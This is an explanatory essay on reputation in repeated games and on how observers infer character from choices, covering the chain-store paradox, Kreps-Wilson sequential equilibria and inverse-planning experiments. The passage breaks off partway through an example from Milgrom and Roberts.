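# Reputation building by agents that plan what others will believe about their type

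## What a reputation is and why acting for one is puzzling

An agent's reputation is what others believe about it because of how it has behaved. An agent that expects to deal again with the same partners, or with people who have heard from them, can choose its actions partly for the beliefs those actions will produce. For example, a shop might replace a faulty kettle without argument partly because it expects other customers to hear of it. Economists have built formal models of such behaviour since the early 1980s, at first for firms and their competitors. Psychologists and computer scientists have since studied it in people and artificial agents.

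In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) describe reputation as a link between past behaviour and expectations of future behaviour that people take for granted. People are suspicious of a stranger selling a watch on a subway platform, but not of an established jeweller offering a special deal. This link needs a justification. If the jeweller could gain by selling a bad watch today, and could have gained just as much by selling one last year, it is not obvious why last year's honesty should make buyers trust the jeweller now.

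### Types, and beliefs about them

The most direct justification is that conduct is evidence. The jeweller has some lasting quality that customers cannot see, but they can infer something about it from last year's sales.

The planner is the agent whose reputation is at stake, and an observer is anyone who sees or hears of its actions and acts on the resulting belief. The planner's type is the hidden fact about it that observers are unsure of, which may be what it wants or what rule it follows. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), one of the field's founding papers, considers a monopolist whose rivals do not know its costs, or do not know whether it simply enjoys being tough. A commitment type follows one fixed rule whatever the consequences, such as "always honour trust" (older papers call such a type "crazy" or "irrational"). A strategic type chooses whatever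 maximises its own total payoff, and it may imitate a commitment type if that raises its payoff. The line between wants and rules is not sharp. As Mailath and Samuelson point out, one can describe a type that always performs some act as a type that gets a payoff of 1 whenever it performs the act and 0 otherwise.

A planner's reputation is the probability that observers assign, after what they have seen, to the planner being a particular type. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, uses the word this way, for the opponents' belief about a player's type. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, determines how this probability changes. If the commitment type is certain to perform an act, then once observers see the act, the planner's new reputation for being that type is the old one divided by the probability they had assigned to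 the act beforehand.

Suppose observers initially assign probability 0.01 to the planner always honouring trust. Otherwise the planner is strategic, and they expect it to honour trust with probability 0.4. The overall probability of an honoured act is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.406. After one honoured act, the planner's reputation rises from 0.01 to 0.01 / 0.406, or about 0.025.

The reputation is now about two and a half times as large, but still tiny. If observers kept expecting a strategic planner to honour trust with probability 0.4, three more honoured acts would raise the reputation to about 0.06, then 0.14, then 0.28. A single betrayal would take it to zero, because a planner that always honours trust never betrays anyone. An honoured act raises the reputation more when observers thought a strategic planner was less likely to honour trust. If they had expected it to do so nine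 times in ten, the first honoured act would have raised the reputation only from 0.01 to 0.011. If they had been certain it would, the reputation would not have changed.

The 0.4 is an assumption for the arithmetic. In a full model, the strategic type chooses that frequency, taking into account what observers will infer, and the modeller has to find a value consistent with the strategic type's interests.

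### The trust game

In a small example game, the observer decides whether to trust the planner or refuse, and the planner decides whether to honour or exploit that trust. Each cell below gives the observer's payoff first and the planner's second.

| | Planner honours | Planner exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Observer trusts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Observer refuses | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the planner honours with probability p, trusting earns the observer p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and refusing earns 0. The observer therefore trusts if p is at least one half. This probability is higher than the reputation because even a strategic planner honours fairly often. In the example above, the reputation starts at 0.01 while p starts at 0.406. After the fourth honoured act, the reputation is only 0.28, but p is 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.4, or about 0.57, so the observer trusts.

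Both sides move at once, so the planner's choice is revealed even when the observer refuses to trust the planner. With these payoffs, a planner loses nothing by building a good record while nobody trusts it. Once somebody does, honouring that trust gives the planner 1 when it could have had 2. In the product-choice game that Mailath and Samuelson use as their example, by contrast, high effort lowers the firm's payoff by 1 whether or not the customer responds to it.

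Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, calls games of this kind one-sided prisoner's dilemmas. In his version, a seller chooses high or low quality and a consumer buys or boycotts, with payoffs five times those in the table. He also includes games between lenders and borrowers, and between investors and the companies whose disclosures they rely on. Only the planner is tempted to cheat in these games, whereas both players are in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The observer prefers trust-and-honour to any other outcome and refuses only in self-defence.

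If the game is played only once, both players get 0 when both could have had 1. Exploiting gives the planner 2 instead of 1 if the observer trusts it, and makes no difference if the observer refuses. The observer therefore expects to be exploited and refuses. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Repetition might rescue them. Suppose the planner is a long-run player, which plays in every period and values the future, and the observers are short-run players, who each play once or care only about the current period. To compare payoffs at different dates, economists multiply each payoff by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 1 in every period forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, compared with 2 at a factor of 0.5. A planner with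 a factor close to 1 is patient, so one would expect it to give up a quick gain of 1 to keep the trust of all later observers.

### The chain-store paradox

That expectation is hard to defend when everyone knows both that the planner is strategic and which period will be the last. The difficulty goes back to a story about shops in Selten's *The chain store paradox* (1974).

A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town, one local rival gets a single chance to open a competing shop. The rivals decide in turn, and everyone sees what has happened so far. *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981) gives the payoffs. A rival who stays out earns 1 and leaves the chain with 5. If the rival enters, the chain can accept the competition, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0. The chain cares about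 its total over the 20 towns, which is 40 if every rival enters and it accepts them all, and would be 100 if it could scare them all away.

Backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of a game towards its start, implies that the chain never fights, even though fighting the first few entrants seems an obvious way to frighten off the rest. In the twentieth town, no later rival is watching, so a price war would cost the chain 2 and gain it nothing. The chain will accept the entrant, and the twentieth rival, who can work this out, will enter. The only use of a fight in the nineteenth town would be to frighten the twentieth rival, who will enter whatever happens. So the chain has no reason to fight there either, and the nineteenth rival enters too. The same step applies to every earlier town, back to the first. By this argument, every rival enters and reputation plays no part.

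The game does have Nash equilibria in which rivals stay out. A rival that expects a price war will not enter, and the chain loses nothing by planning to fight as long as it never has to. Kreps and Wilson set such equilibria aside because a chain that actually faced an entrant would do better to give way than to carry out its threat. Their stricter standard, sequential equilibrium, requires each player's plan to be best from every point at which that player might have to move, given beliefs that follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

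Whether the chain can deter rivals depends on the order of moves. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, let the chain settle its response before it knows whether the rival has entered, and argued that this describes the same decision equally well. The outcome in which the rival stays out and the chain plans to fight then also passes the stricter test, and with 20 towns deterrence becomes possible even though nobody doubts what the chain wants. Both sides of the trust game also move at once, but this does not make trust possible there. A chain that deters its rival never has to carry out its threat, whereas an observer who expects the planner to honour will trust it, and the planner then has to choose between payoffs of 1 and 2. In the last period the observer refuses, the payoffs are 0 whatever happened earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, as it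 does for the shops.

Hardly anyone believes people would behave this way, and Selten did not either. In the abstract of *The Chain Store Paradox* he called it a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning", and he concluded that explaining human behaviour here seems to need some account of limited rationality. Wolitzky gives the example of a longer game with 1,000 rivals, in which the first 100 have entered and the chain has fought every one of them. Backward induction still predicts that the chain will not fight the 101st, although that prediction has just failed 100 times in a row.

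The chain would not be foolish to fight, either. Trockel describes a case where it fights the first seven entrants and the next nine rivals stay out. Those nine towns alone bring in 45, more than the 40 it would get by accepting everyone. Accepting the last four entrants brings its total to 53.

Rosenthal blamed the certainty that backward induction requires at every step. He asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum of money and letting a sensible stranger decide whether both of them got nothing or the stranger got one dollar and they got a million. The stranger has every reason to take the dollar, yet the people he asked invariably said they would settle for a sure sum below a million. If people don't rely completely on a stranger to take a free dollar, it is odd to assume that the first rival relies completely on a chain of 20 such inferences. I think his evidence is only suggestive,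 because it consists of informal answers to a hypothetical question. But a little doubt at the end of the game can grow as one reasons backwards, and by the early towns it may be enough to keep rivals out.

Trockel's diagnosis is that with full information there is "nothing to be learned". The chain cannot persuade anyone that it likes price wars, because everyone knows that it does not. A reputation, in the sense of a belief about type, can form only if others start with some doubt about the type. Kreps and Wilson found that a very small doubt is enough to restore the intuitive behaviour.

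### Two senses of the word

A planner can also have reason to honour trust when everyone is certain of its type, provided the game has no last period. Suppose the trust game repeats forever, and observers trust the planner until it first exploits someone, then refuse from then on. With a discount factor of δ, a planner that always honours trust earns 1/(1 − δ) in total, while one that exploits gets 2 immediately and nothing afterwards. Honouring is therefore at least as good as exploiting when δ is at least one half, the same threshold that Rasmusen finds for a prisoner's dilemma with matching payoffs. He notes that a game with a constant chance of stopping after each period works in much the same way, because further play is always possible. A game that will stop at an unknown date before a known deadline does not, because the time left shrinks towards zero and cooperation unravels backwards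 from the deadline.

Everyone in the story already knows what this planner is, and nobody learns anything about it, yet people would naturally say that it is protecting its reputation. If it exploits an observer, later observers refuse because that is how they respond to a bad record. They are right to refuse, because the planner has no trust left to lose and will exploit from then on. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, separates two senses of reputation by what observers believe. He prefers to call it trust when they expect an agent "to do something", and keeps the word reputation for when they believe the agent "to be something". Rasmusen contrasts a firm that decides to be good with a firm that nature made good.

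The difference affects what a good record can achieve. When nobody doubts the planner's type, the endless game is the same after a thousand honoured acts as it was on the first day. It then also has an equilibrium in which observers refuse for ever, however well the planner behaves. Mailath and Samuelson therefore treat reputation in this sense as a way of interpreting some equilibria that adds nothing to the formal analysis. Doubt about type changes the game itself. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, explains that such doubt creates a built-in connection between past conduct and expected conduct, and so limits which equilibria are possible.

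Real reputations often combine beliefs about type with conventions for responding to past conduct. A buyer may avoid a seller with bad reviews because the reviews suggest the seller is dishonest, or because buyers by convention avoid such sellers, which keeps other sellers honest. Image scores, which are public labels that sum up an agent's past conduct, can support such a convention without anyone holding a belief about type. Cabral finds the same mixture in economic models, many of which include both hidden actions and hidden characteristics, and he sorts the models by which of the two matters more.

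## How observers infer character from choices

In the trust game calculation, observers knew how often a strategic planner would honour trust. Real observers have to estimate such probabilities themselves. When they see a man help his neighbour move a piano, they have to judge how likely a kind man and a selfish man would each be to help.

Cognitive scientists have a standard account of how people infer character from choices, called inverse planning. The observer assumes that people choose roughly what serves their aims, imagines what someone with particular aims would do, and reasons backwards from the choice to the aims behind it. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces the account to work by Baker and colleagues in 2007 and 2009. It covers aims of any kind, including reaching a particular food, but the aims most relevant to reputation are those that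 show how much an actor cares about other people.

### From aims to choices and back

The observer begins by working out what each option a is worth to the actor:

U(a) = v × S(a) + w × O(a)

S(a) is what the actor would get from option a, and O(a) is what the other person would get. The weights v and w measure how much the actor cares about each. A selfish actor has w = 0, and one who cares equally about both people has w = v. An actor with a negative w wants the other person to do badly. In game theory, these weights are the actor's type.

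The softmax rule then turns the values into probabilities of choice:

P(a | v, w) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

The sum runs over every option b that the actor had, including a. The exponential gives better options more weight, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the actor picks the better option. At β = 0 the actor chooses at random, and as β grows the actor becomes almost certain to choose the best option. Because the model allows for error, one odd act doesn't rule out a type, whereas a single betrayal reduced the reputation for always honouring trust to zero.

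Bayes' rule turns the calculation around:

P(v, w | a) ∝ P(a | v, w) × P(v, w)

P(v, w) is what the observer believed about the weights before seeing the choice, and the left-hand side is what the observer believes afterward. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer rescales the results to add up to 1. The update shifts probability from weights that made the choice unlikely to weights that made it likely.

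Erratic choices make a chooser's character harder to infer. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) simulated observers who watched a chooser for 24 rounds and estimated how much the chooser cared about the other player. The observers' final estimates correlated with the true values at 0.93 to 0.95 for the most consistent third of choosers, and at 0.80 to 0.84 for the most erratic third.

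Because the softmax rule sums over all the available options, what an observer infers from a choice also depends on the options the actor turned down. *Constructing Social Preferences From Anticipated Judgments* (Kleiman-Weiner, Shaw and Tenenbaum, 2017) gives the example of a man who awards a colleague $1,000. If the alternative was $100, he seems to like the colleague, but if it was $2,000, he seems to dislike him.

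An agent that cares about another may not appear to if the other needs no help. Chandra and colleagues animated a robot and a cube of cheese in a kitchen. Each wanted to reach a particular tile, and the robot also wanted the cheese to succeed. Both simply pursued these goals. The cheese was already on its tile, so the robot went to its own. An inverse planner could not infer from this whether the robot was helpful or indifferent.

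### Help in public and help unseen

Suppose an observer starts with a belief of 0.5 that someone is kind rather than selfish. A kind person helps with probability 0.9, whether or not anyone is watching. A selfish person helps with probability 0.7 in public, but only 0.2 when they think nobody will find out. If the observer learns that the person helped when they thought nobody would find out, the belief rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.82. Help in public raises it only to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 0.56. It would take about six public acts to move the belief as far as one act the helper thought was private.

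The softmax rule can generate these probabilities if β is 1 and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1.39 units and raises the other person's by 3.58. A selfish person gives the other's gain no weight and helps with probability 0.2, while a kind person weighs it equally with their own and helps with probability 0.9. For a selfish person to help in public with probability 0.7, being seen to help must be worth 2.23 units to them. If kind people valued being seen just as much, they would help in public with probability 0.99, and the belief that a public helper is kind would be 0.59 instead of 0.56.

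The same figures show why costly acts are better evidence. In the last row of the table, the cost of unseen help doubles and everything else stays the same.

| Situation | Kind person helps | Selfish person helps | Belief after help | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| In public | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Unseen, at double the cost | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

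When helping requires a greater sacrifice, kind people help somewhat less often, but selfish people almost never do. Helping is therefore stronger evidence of kindness, while refusing is weaker evidence of selfishness because many kind people would refuse too.

All this assumes the observer knows that selfish people like to look good. An observer who overlooks this will use 0.2 as the chance that a selfish person helps in public as well as in private, and will put the probability that someone is unselfish at 0.82 after one public act of help and 0.99 after three. If a selfish person decides independently each time, the correct probability after three public acts is 0.68, so nearly a third of the people with that record are selfish. A planner that chooses its acts for the beliefs they produce can easily exploit such an observer, which raises the question of whether the planner is deceiving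 anyone. The same observer also judges people who refuse in public too harshly, because selfish people seldom do that.

An observer can also be too suspicious. An observer who treats every kind act as a performance will use 0.7 even for help that the helper believed was secret. The observer's belief that the helper is kind then reaches only 0.56, so kind people get little credit for acts that selfish people would rarely perform.

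### Do people reason this way?

Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023) looked at quiet acts of consideration in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, partly because public help can make observers doubt the helper's motives. A subway rider who offers a pregnant traveller a seat might want to look helpful, while one who just leaves the seat free seems less concerned with looking helpful.

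In four experiments with 40 participants each, an actor took treats from a box of brownies and cupcakes, and a second person got whatever remained. Participants saw what the actor liked and what the actor believed about the other person's tastes, then rated how much the actor cared about each person's preferences.

Participants' judgments depended on what the actor knew. For example, an actor who prefers brownies might find two brownies and two cupcakes in the box. If the actor did not know the other person's tastes, participants thought it considerate to take one of each and rather selfish to take both brownies. If the actor knew that the other person preferred cupcakes, the judgments reversed, because taking both brownies suited everyone and taking one of each suggested that the actor didn't care.

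In the three experiments where participants judged how much an actor cared about another person, the model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.89, 0.87 and 0.91. Simpler rules did much worse in the second and third experiments. A rule based only on how much the actor gave up correlated with ratings at 0.58 and 0.41, and one based only on how much the other person received correlated at 0.01 and 0.35. In the fourth experiment, participants knew how much the actor cared and had to infer what the actor knew about the other person's tastes. The model's correlation with their ratings was again 0.91.

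In the first experiment, the instructions had the actor give treats to the other person, while in the second the actor only chose which treats to keep. The model fit both experiments nearly equally well, so people seem to reason alike about direct and indirect consideration. Davis and colleagues first assumed that a second cupcake is as good as the first. Any two treats are then equally good on average for a person whose tastes are unknown, so the model predicted no credit for leaving that person a choice. Because earlier findings showed that people do give credit for this, Davis and colleagues had to adjust the model to assume that people enjoy each further treat of the same kind less.

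They also standardised both ratings and predictions before comparing them. The correlations therefore show that people's ratings order and space the cases much as the model's predictions do, but not whether beliefs move as far as Bayes' rule requires, which is what the difference between 0.82 and 0.56 concerns.

To follow beliefs over many choices, Stanley and colleagues had 83 students predict how four computer-controlled characters would divide points between themselves and another player. One character wanted both players to do well, one cared only for itself, one wanted to gain points and make the other player lose them, and one preferred to lose points. Most single choices fitted more than one character, so participants had to revise their beliefs gradually.

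The researchers tested whether people place others at a point on a continuous scale of caring or sort them into a few types, as game theorists' models usually do. They scored each model by how improbable it made the participants' predictions, so lower scores are better. The continuous model scored 5,811, while the best of more than 15,000 models with a handful of types scored about 8,470.

For comparison, a model that gave every answer a probability of one half would score about 9,200 if all 83 students made all 160 predictions. The paper's own random baseline scored 13,272, which is easier to beat. The best model with types was thus only slightly better than guessing, while the continuous model typically gave the students' answers a probability of about 0.65. Graded beliefs clearly fit the answers better, but they leave much of what the students did unexplained. Stanley and colleagues add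 that simple types might serve people better where evidence is scarcer or the task more demanding.

In a second experiment, 73 students made such choices and predicted one another's. Most gave a stranger's payoff positive weight, but gave their own about nine times as much. The students correctly expected self-interest to dominate, but they also expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, when the reverse was true. Observers can therefore start from mistaken beliefs about what people are like, even if they update those beliefs sensibly.

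If inverse planning is right, observers should draw weaker conclusions from an act when it has a rival explanation. The wish to look good is one such explanation, but others are easier to test. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, asked what people infer when two characters share a burrito by taking bites directly from it. In their model, an action's value is its reward, minus the effort, minus a discomfort equal to risk × (1 − I)^γ. Risk is how far the act exposes people to each other, and I is how close their relationship is, from 0 (formal) to 1 (intimate). The exponent γ sets how quickly closeness removes the discomfort.

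Participants took a shared burrito as a sign of closeness, but a weaker one when the characters badly wanted the food or when a knife would have been hard to find. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model's predictions correlated with people's changes of belief at about 0.99, close to the highest value that the noise in the ratings allowed. A version that treated intimate acts as direct signs of closeness, without considering desire or effort, failed to predict the weaker inferences in those cases.

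Chen and colleagues averaged over 16 scenarios before computing the correlation of 0.99, which makes the result look better than it is. They also changed how the model weighs the actor's alternatives after seeing where it had gone wrong. However, they predicted each scenario from a model fitted to the other 15, and weights fitted to food sharing also worked for other matters, such as lending someone an unlocked phone or telling them about a painful breakup. These results are good evidence that people discount an act when something else explains it. The experiments are about closeness, which Chen and colleagues stress is not the same as concern for another's welfare. For example, coworkers with a fairly formal relationship may still care a great deal about each other's success.

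### Anticipating the judgment

People who can read others' motives can also work out how their own choices will look. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a model of this in layers. At the bottom is a decision maker who wants others to receive a lot and wants the shares to match what each deserves. Above it is a judge, who sees an allocation and uses inverse planning to infer whether the decision maker favours someone. At the top is a decision maker who runs the judge's inference before acting and chooses by

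U_total(a) = U(a) − k × P(partial | a)

where U(a) is the value of the allocation itself, P(partial | a) is the probability that the judge will infer favouritism, and k is how much the decision maker minds that. Kleiman-Weiner, in *Précis for “Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence”*, describes this as turning the ability to infer desires and beliefs towards oneself.

A test of the model used a scenario in which an employee assigns bonuses to two equally good coworkers. The employee could give one $1,000 and the other $100, or give both the same amount, which varied between trials from nothing to $1,100. One group of 89 people said what they would do as the employee, and another group of 104 judged which coworker the employee liked better.

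When the equal bonus was $100, more than three quarters of the first group chose it, although the unequal split would have given one employee $900 more and the other no less. Even when the equal bonus was $0, almost half preferred it. The second group thought that an employee who made the unequal split was showing favouritism.

People could have wasted the money simply because they dislike unequal outcomes, without thinking about appearances. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which the employee could flip a coin to decide who got the $1,000. The outcome was just as unequal, but judges saw no favouritism in the coin flip. When the equal bonus was $100 or less, people flipped the coin instead of wasting the money. This is the study's strongest result, because the coin changes only what observers can infer about the person choosing.

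For choices alone, the model accounted for 97% of the variation between conditions, compared with 82% for a version in which k, the penalty for looking partial, was set to zero. On data held back from the fitting, the full model accounted for 96% and the version without the penalty for 74%. The fitted k was 1,350 on a scale where an impartial decision maker counts each dollar of bonus as 1, so in the model, being certain to look partial was worse than losing the whole $1,100. All of these choices were hypothetical, so no one lost real money when participants chose to look fair.

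The judge in this model assumes that the decision maker doesn't care how the choice looks, even though the decision maker does. A more suspicious judge would realise that someone with a favourite could choose the equal split to hide it. Participants' ratings fitted the model's judge well, but the question they answered gave them little opportunity to express suspicion. If both employees get the same bonus, even someone who suspects a hidden favourite can't say which employee it is.

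Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues think people may do this partly to see themselves as fair, and not always as a deliberate attempt to impress others. Still, they suspect that someone who carefully manages everyone's opinion of her will behave much like a good person as long as others can see and interpret what she does. She may stop behaving well when she thinks nobody is watching or that her act could be interpreted in several ways. The selfish person in the example, who helps with probability 0.7 in public and 0.2 when unseen, is a simple case.

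### From wants to character

None of these experiments compared the same act with and without an audience, so they don't show how closely the amount by which people discount public help matches Bayes' rule. Stanley and colleagues designed their game to exclude reputation. Davis and colleagues list reputation among the things their model still lacks, though they cite earlier studies in which people did consider reputational motives when judging kind acts.

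The models also largely leave out people who mean harm. Davis and colleagues considered only actors who ranged from indifferent to caring, and assumed that caring actors are more likely to know what others want. They acknowledge that a manipulator also has good reason to learn this. A planner who remembers everyone's favourite cake may therefore be either thoughtful or manipulative.

Judging someone's character takes more than correctly inferring what they want. Participants in these studies predicted choices or judged how much an actor cared, which coworker someone preferred, or how close two people were, but they didn't have to say whether the actor was a good person. Kleiman-Weiner treats moral judgment as a separate problem, and his model of it distinguishes harm the actor intended from harm that was only a side effect.

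In the bonus experiments, when one of two coworkers had earned a better evaluation, most people gave that coworker the larger bonus, in line with merit-based fairness. Yet judges saw the least favouritism in people who ignored merit and gave both coworkers the same bonus. This suggests that looking impartial and rewarding merit can require different choices, and an observer has to decide which matters more.

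Kleiman-Weiner notes that some societies regard favoring relatives as corruption and others as a duty. Two observers could therefore agree exactly on how much a manager cares about her brother, yet one would think better of her for hiring him and the other would think worse.

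## How a strategic player imitates a committed one

Kreps and Wilson kept Selten's chain-store story but made entrants uncertain about the chain's type. The chain is probably "weak", an ordinary business that loses from every price war, but there is a small chance that it is "strong" and would rather fight than accept competition. Only the chain knows which it is. A strong chain fights every entrant, so it behaves like a commitment type. A weak chain is the strategic type, and it can pass for strong as long as it is willing to take the losses from price wars.

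| | Rival's payoff | Weak chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 0 | a |
| Rival enters, chain accepts | b | 0 |
| Rival enters, chain fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Here a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1. A strong chain gets 0 from fighting and −1 from accepting. Rosenthal's payoffs for Selten's story describe the same game in different units, with a = 1.5 and b = 1/2.

A rival that expects a fight with probability f earns b − f on average by entering and 0 by staying out, so it will enter only if f is at most b.

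### Working back from the last town

Let p be the chain's reputation for being strong. Number the rivals in reverse order, so the last is rival 1. When rival 1 arrives, a weak chain has nobody left to impress, so it accepts entry. Only a strong chain would fight, so the risk of a fight is p, and rival 1 stays out if p is above b.

With two rivals left, a weak chain might fight rival 2 to keep rival 1 away. If its reputation p is already above b, it certainly will, because keeping a town to itself is worth more than a price war costs. If p is below b, fighting is worthwhile only if it raises the chain's reputation to b, the level at which rival 1 is willing to stay out. By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight is p / f, where f is the overall probability of a fight, so it reaches b when f = p / b. Rival 2 stays out if f is above b, which means p is above b².

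The same step with three rivals left gives a threshold of b³, and with n left it gives bⁿ. If b is 1/2, the threshold is 0.5 for the last rival, then 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 going backwards. A reputation too weak to deter the last rival can therefore deter an earlier one. The weak chain's own probability of fighting, when p is below bⁿ⁻¹, follows from the risk that it has to produce:

p × (1 − bⁿ⁻¹) / ((1 − p) × bⁿ⁻¹)

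Everyone's choices depend on the past only through the player's reputation, p, so two histories that leave the same reputation and the same number of remaining rivals lead to the same play. Kreps and Wilson say they were lucky to find an equilibrium this simple, because many games of this kind have no such equilibrium.

### A chain with a one-in-ten chance of being strong

The worked example in "Reputation and Imperfect Information" uses a prior probability of 1/10 that the monopolist is committed to fighting entry, and sets b, an entrant's payoff when the monopolist doesn't fight, to 1/2. If a, the monopolist's payoff in a town where no one enters, is 1.5 and there are 20 towns, the game is equivalent to Selten's chain-store game, except that entrants are unsure whether the monopolist is committed to fighting.

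| Rivals left | Reputation | Threshold | Weak chain would fight with probability | Overall risk of a fight | What the rival does | Reputation after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.10 | 0.03 or less | 1 | 1 | Stays out | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.0625 | 7/9 | 0.80 | Stays out | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 1/3 | 0.40 | Enters | 0.25 |
| 2, after one fight | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.50 | Stays out with probability 2/3 | 0.50 |
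| 1, after two fights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Stays out with probability 2/3 | 1 |

In the first 16 towns, a weak chain would fight just as surely as a strong one. This is pooling, where different types act alike and observers learn nothing from the act. Rivals stay out because they expect either type to fight, so no fight takes place. The chain's reputation stays where it began, with rivals putting the chance that it is strong at one in ten.

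Rival 4 also stays out, although a weak chain might now accept entry. Rival 3 enters because the probability of a fight is only 0.40. A weak chain then fights with probability 1/3 and accepts otherwise. If it accepts, everyone knows that it is weak, and the last two rivals enter as well. If it fights, its reputation rises to 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. If rival 2 then stays out, the reputation remains at 0.25, which is too low to deter rival 1.

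In Selten's units, a weak chain earns 5 in each of the first 17 towns and expects an average of 2 in each of the last three, for a total of 91. It would earn only 40 if everyone were sure it was weak.

Against rival 3, the only stable arrangement is for the weak chain to fight sometimes, so that a fight is good evidence of strength but not proof. If it always fought, rival 2 would learn nothing from a fight, because both types would have fought. The chain's reputation would stay at 0.10, rival 2 would enter, and the price war would have brought no return, so the weak chain would prefer to accept entry. But if it always accepted, a single fight would prove strength and keep rivals out of the last two towns, so it would prefer to fight.

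A weak chain will randomise only if fighting and accepting are worth the same to it. Accepting yields 0 for the rest of the game. Fighting lowers its payoff by 1 now, so it must bring an expected later gain of exactly 1, which happens when rival 2 stays out with probability 1/a. Rival 2 is willing to randomise because a reputation of exactly 0.25 makes it indifferent between entering and staying out. Each side's probabilities keep the other indifferent, which is common in game theory but hard to take literally as a description of how managers decide.

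### Why the contested stretch stays short

The threshold bⁿ depends on how many rivals are left, not on how many there were at the start. Adding a thousand towns to the beginning of the game adds a thousand rivals that stay out and doesn't change play in the last three towns. Samuelson (2012), in *Reputations*, describes an initial phase without entry, which takes up virtually all of the game as the game gets longer, followed by a terminal phase of fixed length.

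Bayes' rule also explains the limit. A rival enters only if the risk of a fight is at most b, so every entry that ends in a fight multiplies the reputation by at least 1/b. With b = 1/2, the reputation at least doubles each time. A reputation of 0.10 can double only three times, because a probability can't exceed 1. A reputation of one in a thousand can double nine times and one in a million 19 times, so making the initial reputation a thousand times smaller exposes only ten more towns to entry.

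If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong, 991 of 1,000 rivals stay out, whereas all 1,000 enter if they are certain it is not. This difference resolves the paradox, but only if the game is long enough. In Selten's game with 20 towns, a prior below about one in a million would not deter even the first rival.

The chain must also be fairly patient. If its discount factor is below 1/(a + 1), which is 0.4 with Selten's payoffs, a weak chain gives way to the first entrant, because even deterring every later entrant would not make up for the loss from a price war now.

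Kreps and Wilson find almost the same equilibrium when both sides move at once and a weak chain does worse by fighting, whatever the rival does. A small doubt about a player's type can therefore lead that player to act in a way that is probably against its immediate interest, such as honouring trust.

### What rivals conclude from an act that should not happen

In the early towns both types would fight, so acceptance has probability zero and Bayes' rule does not determine what rivals should believe if they see it. Kreps and Wilson assume that rivals would take it as proof of weakness. They could assume something milder, but in the example an early acceptance must still lower the reputation from 0.10 to below 1/16. If the reputation stayed between those two values, the same 17 rivals would stay out, so a weak chain would lose nothing by accepting and would no longer want to fight.

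A similar limit applies to a chain that has already shown itself to be weak and then fights rival 2. If the fight convinced rival 1, which moves next, that the chain was more likely strong than not, rival 1 would stay out, and every exposed chain would want to fight rival 2. The equilibrium therefore holds only if rivals don't let a ruined reputation recover that easily. Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that reputation in their model is easily destroyed, and add that its power seems to come partly from this fragility.

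Strange beliefs can support other sequential equilibria. Suppose there are two rivals, b = 1/2, and the chain is strong with probability 2/3. In one equilibrium, the first rival enters and both types accept, because a fight would make the second rival lower its estimate that the chain is strong from 2/3 to 1/4 and enter. Bayes' rule doesn't exclude this belief, since neither type ever fights the first rival. Kreps and Wilson exclude it by requiring that a record with more fights never make the chain look less strong. Under that condition, every sequential equilibrium follows the path described above, except for some freedom when the prior falls exactly on a threshold.

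### The version with fixed rules

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), a companion article in the same journal issue, reached a similar result from a different kind of doubt about the chain. In the model, rivals suspect that the chain may follow a fixed rule, either fighting every entrant or never fighting, rather than calculating. A chain that does calculate always loses from a price war in a single town, but the size of the loss varies and only the chain knows it. Rivals also differ in what they could earn elsewhere.

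In this model, a calculating chain fights if its loss is below a cut-off, which becomes stricter as fewer towns remain. Nobody has to randomise, but rivals still can't predict what the chain will do because they don't know its costs. The 1/3 in the earlier example can then be read more naturally as the share of weak chains whose loss from fighting is below the cut-off. A reputation consists of what past fights have ruled out, since a chain that has fought late in the game cannot have a very high cost of fighting.

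This is also the only sequential equilibrium, even without extra conditions on beliefs. A chain whose rule is to fight entry cannot accept it just because rivals would see acceptance as a sign of strength, so that belief cannot support another equilibrium.

Milgrom and Roberts calculate the maximum number of entrants a chain could face if it fought every one. Suppose every rival would earn at least 0.75 elsewhere, on a scale where it earns 0 in a price war and 1 if it enters peacefully. In Kreps and Wilson's notation, b is then at most 0.25. If rivals initially believe there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain always fights, it faces at most four entrants, however many towns it has. The limit rises to nine if they put the chance at one in a million, and to 14 at one in a billion.

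They also show that rivals need not doubt the chain's motives themselves. In their example there are two rivals and three equally likely situations:

- In A, the chain fights automatically.
- In B and C, it loses 0.2 by fighting, gets 0 by sharing the market and gets 1 if a rival stays out.

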